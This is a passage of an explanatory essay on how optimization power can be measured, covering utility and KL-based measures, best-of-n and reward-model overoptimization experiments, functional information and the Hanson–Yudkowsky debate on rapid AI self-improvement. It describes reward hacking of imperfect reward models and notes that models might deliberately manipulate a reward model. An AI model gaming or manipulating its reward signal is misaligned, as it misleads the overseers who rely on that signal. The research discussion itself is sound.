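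The second criticism is mistaken, because the baseline excludes the optimizer. Suppose an observer gives a room a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a cleaning robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, even if the observer knew exactly what it would do. Excluding the optimizer can be difficult, though, as Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety, has argued about the drive to the airport. To obtain a baseline, Yudkowsky has to forget that his friend is steering while keeping everything else he knows, which requires him to have already identified the friend as an agent.

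*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) accepts that such measures are relative. It defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress toward its goal, and argues that a quantity can depend on a goal and still be fundamental, since information depends on prior probabilities and energy on a frame of reference. The argument is sound but limited. If two people agree on a preference ordering, a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one, whatever baseline they choose. But the baseline does affect the size of the difference and how results compare across tasks, and an analyst would need those comparisons to say that one mind is a certain amount more powerful than another.

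Researchers can avoid choosing a baseline by proving results that hold for every baseline. Cross and colleagues call an AI's values catastrophic only if optimizing for them leads to the worst result for people under every kind of optimizer and from every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. But their definition applies in the limit of unlimited optimization power, where the starting distribution no longer matters, so it can't be used to compare two optimizers of limited power.

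### Taking account of how much better a result is

Armstrong had criticized the measure because bits show how rare a solution is, not how good it is. Some readers defended this feature. They argued that if half of all solutions to a problem achieve at least 99 percent of the possible value, another 100 bits of optimization can hardly improve the result because the problem is easy to solve approximately, and the AI may still be very capable. This argument accounts for how a high score can accompany a small gain, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how much an AI could change the world, which was Armstrong's concern.

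Several attempts to use utilities instead had trouble because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. One, by the researcher John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities proportional to 2^utility. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the extra bits gained by an action then equal the extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. Alex Altair, another researcher, tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by the current size of expected utility. The result no longer depends on the unit, but it still depends on the zero. Adding 100 to every utility turns a rise from 1 to 2, a gain of 100 percent, into a rise from 101 to 102, a gain of about 1 percent.

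The version in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that sets the zero at the utility of the worst outcome, u_min, uses shares of the baseline's expected utility instead of shares of its probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min), over y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min), over all y ]

Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best one scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits. The worse the added outcome is, the closer the score gets to Yudkowsky's original one, which here is log₂ 3. The post instead says that an imaginary disaster can make the score arbitrarily low.

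MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, then asked whether any formula could do better. They wrote down six requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- If expected utility stays at its baseline level, the score is zero.
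- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

They proved that any measure satisfying all six is just the gain in expected utility, expressed in some chosen unit. For example, the gain could be divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes x₁ and x₂:

OP = (expected utility after − expected utility before) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

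The proof isn't a strict impossibility result, because the seventh requirement, that a measure be "interesting and not weird", is informal. A cleverly chosen unit might still produce a useful measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the proof as moderately strong evidence that no unit will, and considered giving up one of the other six requirements.

The requirement they gave up was the last. Scott Garrabrant had suggested measuring how much an action disturbs the world, and giving credit only for the least disturbance that would do as much good. The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

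D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence between two distributions is zero if they are the same and grows as they differ. When an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest divergence between the baseline p and any distribution q with at least as much expected utility as the action. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest divergence needed to get back to the baseline level.

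A case from their proofs shows why this might be an improvement. The table uses the three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4.

| Distribution of outcomes | Expected utility | Average optimization power | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: all three equally likely | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Even chance of the worst or the best | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.02 bits |

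Yudkowsky's measure ranks the three in the reverse of their order by expected utility. The gamble scores highest, although its expected utility is lower than that of leaving things alone. Garrabrant's measure ranks them correctly. It gives the certain middle outcome only 0.14 bits because a much smaller change, to probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, would also give an expected utility of 3.

The new measure has drawbacks. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's version gives an infinite score to anyone who secures the single best outcome for certain, because the divergence involves dividing by a probability of zero. Swapping p and q inside the divergence would give 1.58 bits in this example, the same as Yudkowsky's measure. Without the sixth requirement, an action's score is no longer the average of its possible outcomes' scores. The measure applies to distributions, so it can't measure how many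 bits of optimization went into a particular car.

MacDermott later worked on a different question, which is how far a system's behavior looks like the pursuit of a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider every level of success an agent with a given goal might have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. Their measure is how well the most predictive of these policies predicts the system's behavior, minus how well a uniformly random policy predicts it. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the result.

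In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, its goal-directedness is 0.28 bits. The table compares its goal-directedness with its average optimization power, measured against a random choice of direction.

| Chance that the mouse gets the cheese | Average optimization power | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
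| 50% | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.8 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same full score as one that always finds it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to be accidents. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark cases of avoidance. Their measure suits an observer who wants to detect a goal, as in the tests for agents in the previous section, but it doesn't show how much the mouse gained by getting the cheese.

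Others think the search for a utility-based measure is misguided. In the discussion of the 2023 work, Altair argued that optimization only moves a system up an ordering, and that utilities become necessary when an agent must choose between gambles. If five states are ranked from A (worst) to E (best), the ranking doesn't determine whether to prefer a 70 percent chance of D with a 30 percent chance of B, or a 60 percent chance of E with a 40 percent chance of A. Natural selection doesn't make such choices, because it doesn't plan. But an ordering makes it hard to judge a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* notes that ranks can't properly be added or averaged, so an analyst has to pick one moment, such as the one with the median rank. The minds in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate do plan under uncertainty, so the lack of utilities matters for them.

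### Robustness instead of improbability

Flint (2020) dropped the probability calculation in *The ground of optimization*. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its "basin of attraction", toward a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by making a guess and improving it in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer. Builders constructing a house from a blueprint will likewise replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A billiard table isn't an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the balls are in motion will usually change where they all come to rest.

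Flint's definition handles a puzzle the researcher Daniel Filan had raised about measures based on improbability. A bottle cap keeps water in a small space, where its molecules would be unlikely to stay if they could leave. If each molecule had an even chance of being outside, keeping ten of them in would score 10 bits. Flint replied that a capped bottle doesn't draw water in from a larger set of states, because nothing brings a molecule back if it gets out.

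The definition also allows for degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many positions, but a barrier will stop it. A robot designed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance, so Flint calls it more robust. It is also vulnerable in new ways, since changing one bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot or make it push the ball uphill. Robustness therefore has many dimensions, and Flint doesn't combine them into a single number.

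To say that the target set is small, an analyst has to compare the sizes of two sets of states, which again takes a measure much like a baseline. Readers also pointed out that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step has no intermediate guess to disturb, yet it seems to optimize.

A more serious limitation here is that Flint's optimizing systems need not be intelligent. A ball in a valley is one, and so is a tree that regrows its cut branches. One reader argued that an agent also has to learn, so that it can succeed in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Flint deliberately avoided dividing the world into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. When a person makes money, he thought, asking which part of the system does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet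 or its star does the orbiting. But comparing two minds requires separating each one from its surroundings.

The question remains open. *Defining optimization*, an undated page by Cross and colleagues' research group, Dovetail, says there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The group is inclined to count even simple systems that settle into a fixed state as optimizers, and to reserve the word "agents" for the more interesting ones.

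### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put the variety of environments at the center of their definition. In 2007 they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed a formula for it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) gives it as:

I(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

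Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is how well it performs in environment μ, for example the total reward it collects. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

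The formula avoids some of the problems above. It doesn't depend on a single task, and it uses the amount of reward rather than a ranking. But each environment comes with its own rewards, whereas Yudkowsky hoped an observer could work out what the agent wants. The formula also has no term for the amount of computation an agent uses, and nobody can calculate the formula's value exactly.

Its weights raise the same kind of difficulty as the baseline, because they depend on the length of each environment's program, which depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, one that rewards pressing a left button and one that rewards pressing a right button. Agent A always presses left and agent B always presses right. If the left-button program is 10 bits long and the right-button program is 12, A scores 2⁻¹⁰ and B scores 2⁻¹², so A comes out four times as intelligent.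 On a machine where the lengths are swapped, B comes out four times as intelligent, and if the environments are weighted equally, the agents tie.

In general, switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the constant can be as large as a program that translates between the two machines. A 20-bit difference in K changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is unbiased only if the choice of machine is restricted. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger 2015 result for the theory of prediction behind these weights, in which Jan Leike and Hutter gave examples of how any policy can be optimal on some machine.

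Legg and Hutter justified the preference for simplicity by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. A principle for choosing between explanations doesn't obviously determine which tasks should count most in a test of intelligence. Someone who wants an AI to design medicines may care little about how it performs in the simplest computable environments.

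Researchers have tried to make the choice more concrete. *Artificiality's First Exam* uses a language model as the reference machine for a test based on finding the program behind a sequence. This fixes the weights, though a different language model could give different ones. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* replaces the infinite sum with a list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight wᵢ and a performance Pᵢ between 0 and 1:

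I(π) = w₁P₁(π) + w₂P₂(π) + … + wₙPₙ(π)

Anyone can calculate this version once they have chosen the tasks and weights. The paper treats the result as a property of an algorithm and its hardware together, much as the participants in the dispute over exhaustive search did.

If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. But comparing agents this way yields only a partial ordering, like the one Yudkowsky said he might have to accept. It can't rank Deep Blue against a person who plays chess badly but can build a wagon.

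## Experiments that measure optimization in bits

Researchers have measured quantities similar to optimization power in language models, RNA molecules and small simulated worlds. In these systems they can calculate or sample the baseline distribution and have a definite way to rank outcomes, whereas nobody can measure the optimization in a car. The experiments can therefore test whether the number of bits measured in a system predicts anything else about it.

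### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring model rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated answer. The baseline is a single answer from the model, and the ratings determine the ordering. The scoring model is usually a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer.

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the baseline, the same quantity that Garrabrant's measure uses. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each answer, averaged over the selected answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

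For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, provided that no answers tie:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

When n is 64, ln 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the divergence is about 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits. The first term reflects the best answers the model could write, which become n times as likely. The second term is subtracted because the winning answer is usually a little below the best, and the probability of such answers rises by a smaller factor.

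Yudkowsky's measure gives somewhat higher figures for the same selection. The table uses the scoring model's ranking for both.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 4 | 0.9 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 64 | 4.6 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 10.8 bits |
| 60,000 | 14.4 bits | 16.7 bits |

Once n is large, each doubling adds about one bit to both measures, as in any blind search.

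These bits can limit how much better the answers get. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the answers' true quality follows a bell curve, a divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-64, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and a perfect scoring model would achieve about 2.3. Doubling the limit takes four times the divergence. Despite Armstrong's objection, bits do limit solution quality here, but only because the distribution of quality is known.

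### Optimizing an imperfect score

Real scoring models make mistakes, and strong selection can exploit those mistakes. The standard experiment on this is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers against a smaller model's score and scored the results with the gold model.

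The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the optimization against the smaller model continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the curves that fit the gold score best were:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to earn higher scores. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 answers. If the curve continued, the whole gain would disappear at d = 4 (16 nats), which takes about 24 million answers.

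Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then predicted the results well when they tested up to 60,000. They call this a "true advance prediction", and it is good evidence that a measure of this kind can forecast behavior somewhat beyond the data used to build it. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak for different sizes.

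"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers two explanations for why answers first improve and then get worse as selection for a reward model's score grows stronger. Part of any reward model's score is noise, so selection partly favors answers that the model happens to overrate. Ordinary random errors would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The reversal probably comes from answers unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn, for instance, that longer answers are better, and go on favoring length after it has stopped helping.

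Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, and those changes still add to the divergence. Consistent with this, the two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by the score they were optimizing. The added divergence is a problem for anyone who hopes to compare natural selection with human engineers on one scale. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this particular fault, because a change that doesn't affect an answer's rank adds no bits.

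Later experiments have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n has the same problem when n is large, and studies a version that doesn't always pick the top-rated answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose and then fell as n increased. Because these problems have correct answers, that result doesn't depend on using a model in place of human judges.

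Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tried values of n up to 8,192. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence in nats. Once K passes log M, further selection gains little, because the scoring model doesn't contain enough information to choose well. More data helps slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, which turns 600 comparisons into about 130 billion.

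The experiments tested the part of the formula about data. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality, against 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But log M without the square root accounted for 99.0 percent, and the statistical test could not distinguish the two. The test favored the square root for the two larger models. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to around 95 or 96 percent. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

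### Functional information in molecules

Biologists arrived at nearly the same formula as Yudkowsky five years earlier. In 2003, Jack Szostak proposed measuring the "functional information" of a molecule by how few others of the same size do a given job as well. He, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues developed the idea in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007), which defines it as:

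I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

Here E is a degree of function, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a target, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that do at least that well. Degree of function replaces Yudkowsky's preference ordering, and the baseline usually gives every configuration the same probability. For example, if about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible ten-letter messages would bring the fire department to the right street, as MAINSTFIRE would, each of them has about 37 bits.

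Chemists can make enormous numbers of random RNA strands and pick out those that bind to a chosen molecule. In 2004, James Carothers, Szostak and colleagues compared eleven kinds of RNA that bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells. They found that binding ten times as tightly took about ten more bits, so such strands are about a thousand times rarer. They had to estimate the bits from the way each strand folds, which they acknowledged was difficult. *RNACompress* later measured the complexity of the same eleven folds in a different way and also found that the more complex ones tended to bind more tightly.

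How much performance improves with each added bit therefore has to be discovered separately for each system. Each additional ten bits multiplies the RNA's binding strength by ten, but when performance follows a bell curve, each additional ten bits improves it by less than the previous ten did.

The rate can also vary within one system. In the 2007 work, Hazen and colleagues generated 10 million random programs, each 300 instructions long, in a simulated world called Avida, and counted how many times each program carried out a simple logical operation. The number of programs fell fairly smoothly as the count rose, but dropped abruptly after 48 and again after 58. They suggest that the programs belong to several families, each with its own maximum count. If so, going from 48 to 49 means finding a program from a rarer family, so a small improvement requires an unusually large number of bits.

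Sample size also limits how many bits this method can measure. With a sample of ten million programs, the rarest measurable result is one in ten million, or about 23 bits. The largest RNA experiments start with about 10¹⁶ strands, which raises the limit to about 53 bits. Yudkowsky's examples, such as a car or a rabbit, are far beyond either limit.

### The proposed law of increasing functional information

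*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new law of nature, that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. The paper applies this law to minerals and to the chemical elements formed in stars, as well as to life. For a mineral, the function is to persist, so stable arrangements of atoms count as selected.

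The main objection is that nobody can test it. Wong and colleagues accept that they can't calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because they would need to know how well every possible configuration performs. Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival theory of complexity, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) that "there is no way to test it objectively". Hazen replied that nobody can calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, yet approximations are good enough to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison is weak because navigators can check their approximations against the asteroids' observed positions, while no one has a similar check for the functional information of a living cell.

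Quanta Magazine also describes the Avida work as showing that functional information rose while programs evolved. The published results come from randomly generated programs, so they show how rare each level of performance is, not a trend over time. Szostak's RNA experiments do show a rise over repeated rounds of selection. But the chemists were selecting for tighter binding, and by definition a tighter binder never has less functional information than a weaker one. Likewise, under the proposed law, functional information can't fall, by definition, when selection improves a function and the set of possibilities doesn't shrink. Any further content in the law must concern which systems undergo such selection and for how long, and the law doesn't give a rate.

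Another critic, Root-Bernstein, argued that complexity evolves like any other trait, and noted that simple organisms remain common. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that the law allows simple things to persist, and that some systems, such as atoms and minerals, approach a limit.

The 2023 paper suggests one test, on Saturn's moon Titan. If graphene, a form of carbon that stores hydrogen well, has formed on the surface, it could help replace the methane that sunlight destroys and so maintain the atmosphere. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission may be able to look for the graphene. A self-sustaining cycle like this would fit the proposal, but finding one would not by itself measure optimization in bits.

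### Goal-directedness in simulated agents and language models

Measures of goal-directedness quantify how well a goal predicts a system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tested theirs in a simulated four-by-ten grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Wind pushes the agent an extra square toward the cliff 30 percent of the time. Among agents that acted at random between 10 and 90 percent of the time, measured goal-directedness fell toward zero as randomness increased.

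They then enlarged the goal region in steps, from one square to four along each edge of its corner. An agent that played perfectly now scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. Optimization power falls for the same reason when a target gets bigger. But when the algorithm had to infer the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and appeared to be aiming only for those. The measure correctly detected that the agent had a goal, but the inferred goal was narrower than the real one.

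Language models are harder to test. If producing a particular text can count as a goal, any model that always gives the same output gets the maximum score for optimizing toward that output, which is the same problem as with the thirty coin flips. The goal therefore has to concern something other than the text, such as the result of a task.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes that approach, with tasks that involve measuring and stacking blocks. It compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A goal-directedness score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance. If random choices would produce a tower 10 centimeters high, the model's abilities would allow 30, and it builds one of 25, its score is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of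 the ability it has. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also varies the environment and examines the model's internal representations, because behavior in one setting can fit several goals.

The strongest of this evidence, from best-of-n selection, supports using bits to predict the results of selection when the baseline and the ordering are known. It does not bear directly on how fast AI will progress. In each experiment, people decided how many answers to draw, how large a reward model to train or how many rounds of selection to run, and the formulas, like Yudkowsky's, have no term for time. None of the systems redesigned the process that was selecting them. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might fail once models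 can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

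## The argument from the history of optimization to rapid self-improvement

Yudkowsky based his forecast of how fast AI would improve on claims about how optimization processes change, which he drew from the history of life and technology. He set out the argument in June 2008, and he and Hanson returned to it in their debate later that year. He concluded that an AI able to redesign itself would almost certainly either stall or improve very rapidly.

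### What sets the speed of optimization

Yudkowsky attributes the speed of an optimization process to three factors. "Optimization slope" is how many better options lie near the current one and how much better they are. "Optimization resources" are what the search can use, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population. "Optimization efficiency" is how much searching the process does with its resources, which depends on how the process works.

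The factors can affect one another. If an adaptation helps a species get more food, its population may grow, which gives natural selection more mutations to work with. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of the population. If the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones, the best of 1,000 mutations is typically about 7.5 times as good as the average, and the best of a million about 14.4 times. Growing from 1,000 to a million mutations would therefore only about double the speed. He expected the gains to stop once the population was large enough to try every nearby mutation, and noted that biologists could test this in a laboratory.

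The scheme is flexible enough to fit almost any history. Yudkowsky conceded that his theories had "lots of parameters", but gave no values for them. The boundaries between the factors are also unclear. DNA, for example, separated the storage of genetic information from the chemical work of the cell. Yudkowsky first described this as opening up new options for evolution to search, then suggested that such a drastic change might count as a change to evolution itself, joking that his abstractions were "already breaking down".

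### The protected level

The argument depends on separating the object level, the things being improved, from the meta level, the process that improves them. In biology, cats and butterflies are at the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is at the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than that cycle because a very long period of optimization produced the cat, while the cycle began by accident.

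Few products of evolution have changed the cycle. Yudkowsky's main example is sex, which added the mixing of genes from two parents. He argues that such changes are rare because natural selection can't favor a trait for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The trait also has to help its carriers within the next generation or two.

He describes human progress similarly. Science and technology build on earlier advances, but the brains that produce them have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. Writing and science changed how people think, though he considers their effect on the brain shallow. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little, which suggests that science depends heavily on the human brain.

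Yudkowsky calls this unchanging structure a "protected" level. He compares the history of optimization to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to be near better ones, but "the jumper doesn't change its legs". Progress can speed up because each discovery makes others possible, even though the searcher stays the same.

Hanson saw no reason to single out changes to minds, since many innovations have let people improve something that was previously fixed and have made other improvements easier. Better transport, for instance, lets people trade over a wider area, so they can specialize more, including in making better transport. Yudkowsky replied that by "recursive" he meant a new loop from the end of a chain of optimization back to the design of an optimizer near its start, as when minds rather than evolution make minds. Better transport isn't recursive in this sense,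 because it doesn't change the engineers' brains. The distinction matters for forecasting only if changes to an optimizer affect growth differently from other innovations.

### Hanson's historical test

Hanson took the argument to imply that innovations can be ranked by how much they raise growth. The largest increases should come from a new dominant optimizer, such as natural selection or human brains with culture. Changes to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should come next, followed by object-level innovations. He called this view "meta-level determinism" and compared it with five major events in the fossil record. The table adds Yudkowsky's later comments on those events.

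| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened up many new options; whether they changed evolution itself is "a matter of taste" |
| Filament-forming microbes | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled organisms with nuclei | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | The clearest change to evolution itself |
| Animals | 0.6 | Opened up many new options without changing evolution |

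Hanson thought that perhaps two of the five were changes to an existing optimizer and that none was a new one. According to the ranking, the beginning of human culture should have been among the largest events, but it was much less noticeable than any of the five. Because the fossil record is poor, he concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

Hanson considered the evidence from human history clearer. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, but the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have raised them far more than the other two. The causes of farming and industry didn't seem to fit the ranking either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson thought farming began when people had gradually learned enough about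 plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

The test surprised Yudkowsky, who replied that population and output don't measure the speed of optimization. In his example, wolves can become fewer as they become more efficient. A human population can likewise shrink when weapons become deadlier. In a very competitive industry, a machine that cuts costs by 30 percent may leave its owners no richer, because their customers get the savings.

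Biologists had the same difficulty measuring evolutionary progress. Yudkowsky cited George Williams, who pointed out in 1966 that the "simple" liver fluke, a parasite of snails and sheep, has a far more complex life cycle than a frog. Yudkowsky would instead measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. He expected sexual reproduction to have sped this up, but he couldn't say whether fossils should then show more new species or fewer, since interbreeding also holds a population together.

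Farming hadn't occurred to him as a major innovation. In his terms, the discovery that seeds grow into crops had no direct significance for optimization. But farming supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, so many more brains were at work, even if poor nutrition made each a little worse. Later, surplus crops supported governments, cities and specialized professions, and people in the cities invented writing.

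Yudkowsky also rejected the ranking. He argued that an object-level innovation can have a huge effect if it opens up enough new options, and that most of the historical record should reflect such innovations because changes to the optimizer are rare. Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depends on much more than its level. But Yudkowsky had written in his June post that after changes such as sex or science, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speedup if such changes didn't cause the past ones. He added that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there was other data Yudkowsky could connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that a loose prediction doesn't have to fit the data as exactly as a precise one does.

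Hanson's test is not strong evidence against the theory, because the five fossil events are conspicuous changes in living things and nobody measured how much they raised growth. But Yudkowsky's defense also weakens his own case. If population, output and fossils are poor measures of the speed of optimization, they can't be used to show that changing an optimizer speeds up optimization. The last step of his argument relies on curves fitted to this same history.

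### Folding the graph

Yudkowsky thought the graph to extend was one of optimization power put in against optimized product that comes out, rather than one of progress against time. For human researchers, a certain amount of thought produces a certain amount of technology. An AI could have a similar graph, but one of its products would be a better AI. Its output would then become its next input, which Yudkowsky calls folding the graph in on itself.

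Someone might ask an AI to find a better way to store memories than method X. This would be an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses method X and could install the replacement in itself. Yudkowsky compares this kind of self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond instead of spending it.

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee lasting growth. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can also process its own code. In Yudkowsky's example, it makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the extra speed to find a few more improvements. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never passes 25 percent. He uses k for the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before, so here k is 0.2.

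A closer precedent is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It had rules for solving problems and rules for modifying rules, including themselves. For example, it revised "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it eventually stopped finding useful changes, even though Lenat helped by discarding bad rules. Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of a search. This fits Hanson's warning that a system able to change its own workings can't necessarily improve them.

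### Engelbart's missing feedback

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's laboratory, Hanson's example of tools improving tools, failed to pull ahead because k was far below 1. Most of the mental work of invention happens in brain processes that people can't observe, and Engelbart's tools couldn't improve those. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten the effort they spent struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent.

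Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 percent more productive than one without any. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that lead to better tools for making tools matter to this argument. Even a 50 percent gain in office work, he argued, is a one-time gain if it doesn't lead to others. He wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

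A small team also creates little of the progress it uses. If it creates 1 percent, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. The other 99 percent comes from engineers elsewhere, who don't have its tools. Yudkowsky thought an AI might escape this limit by taking over more and more of those engineers' intellectual work.

This reply explains Engelbart's failure, but it also means that an AI, to succeed, would have to improve most of the work its own progress depends on. Hanson doubted that a few insights would make this possible. In 2010 he compared minds to cities, arguing that nobody expects a deep theory of cities to produce one suddenly far better than New York, because a city works well by getting many interdependent details right. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, which in turn depended mostly on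 deep insights. Nobody had built a general AI, so neither man could check his view against one.

### Flat or explosive

Yudkowsky's final premise combines the two histories. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, which also stayed roughly constant, then improved technology exponentially or faster. He claimed that fitting any reasonable set of curves to this record, then feeding the output back into the optimizer, gives a result that is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". Progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a possibility he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

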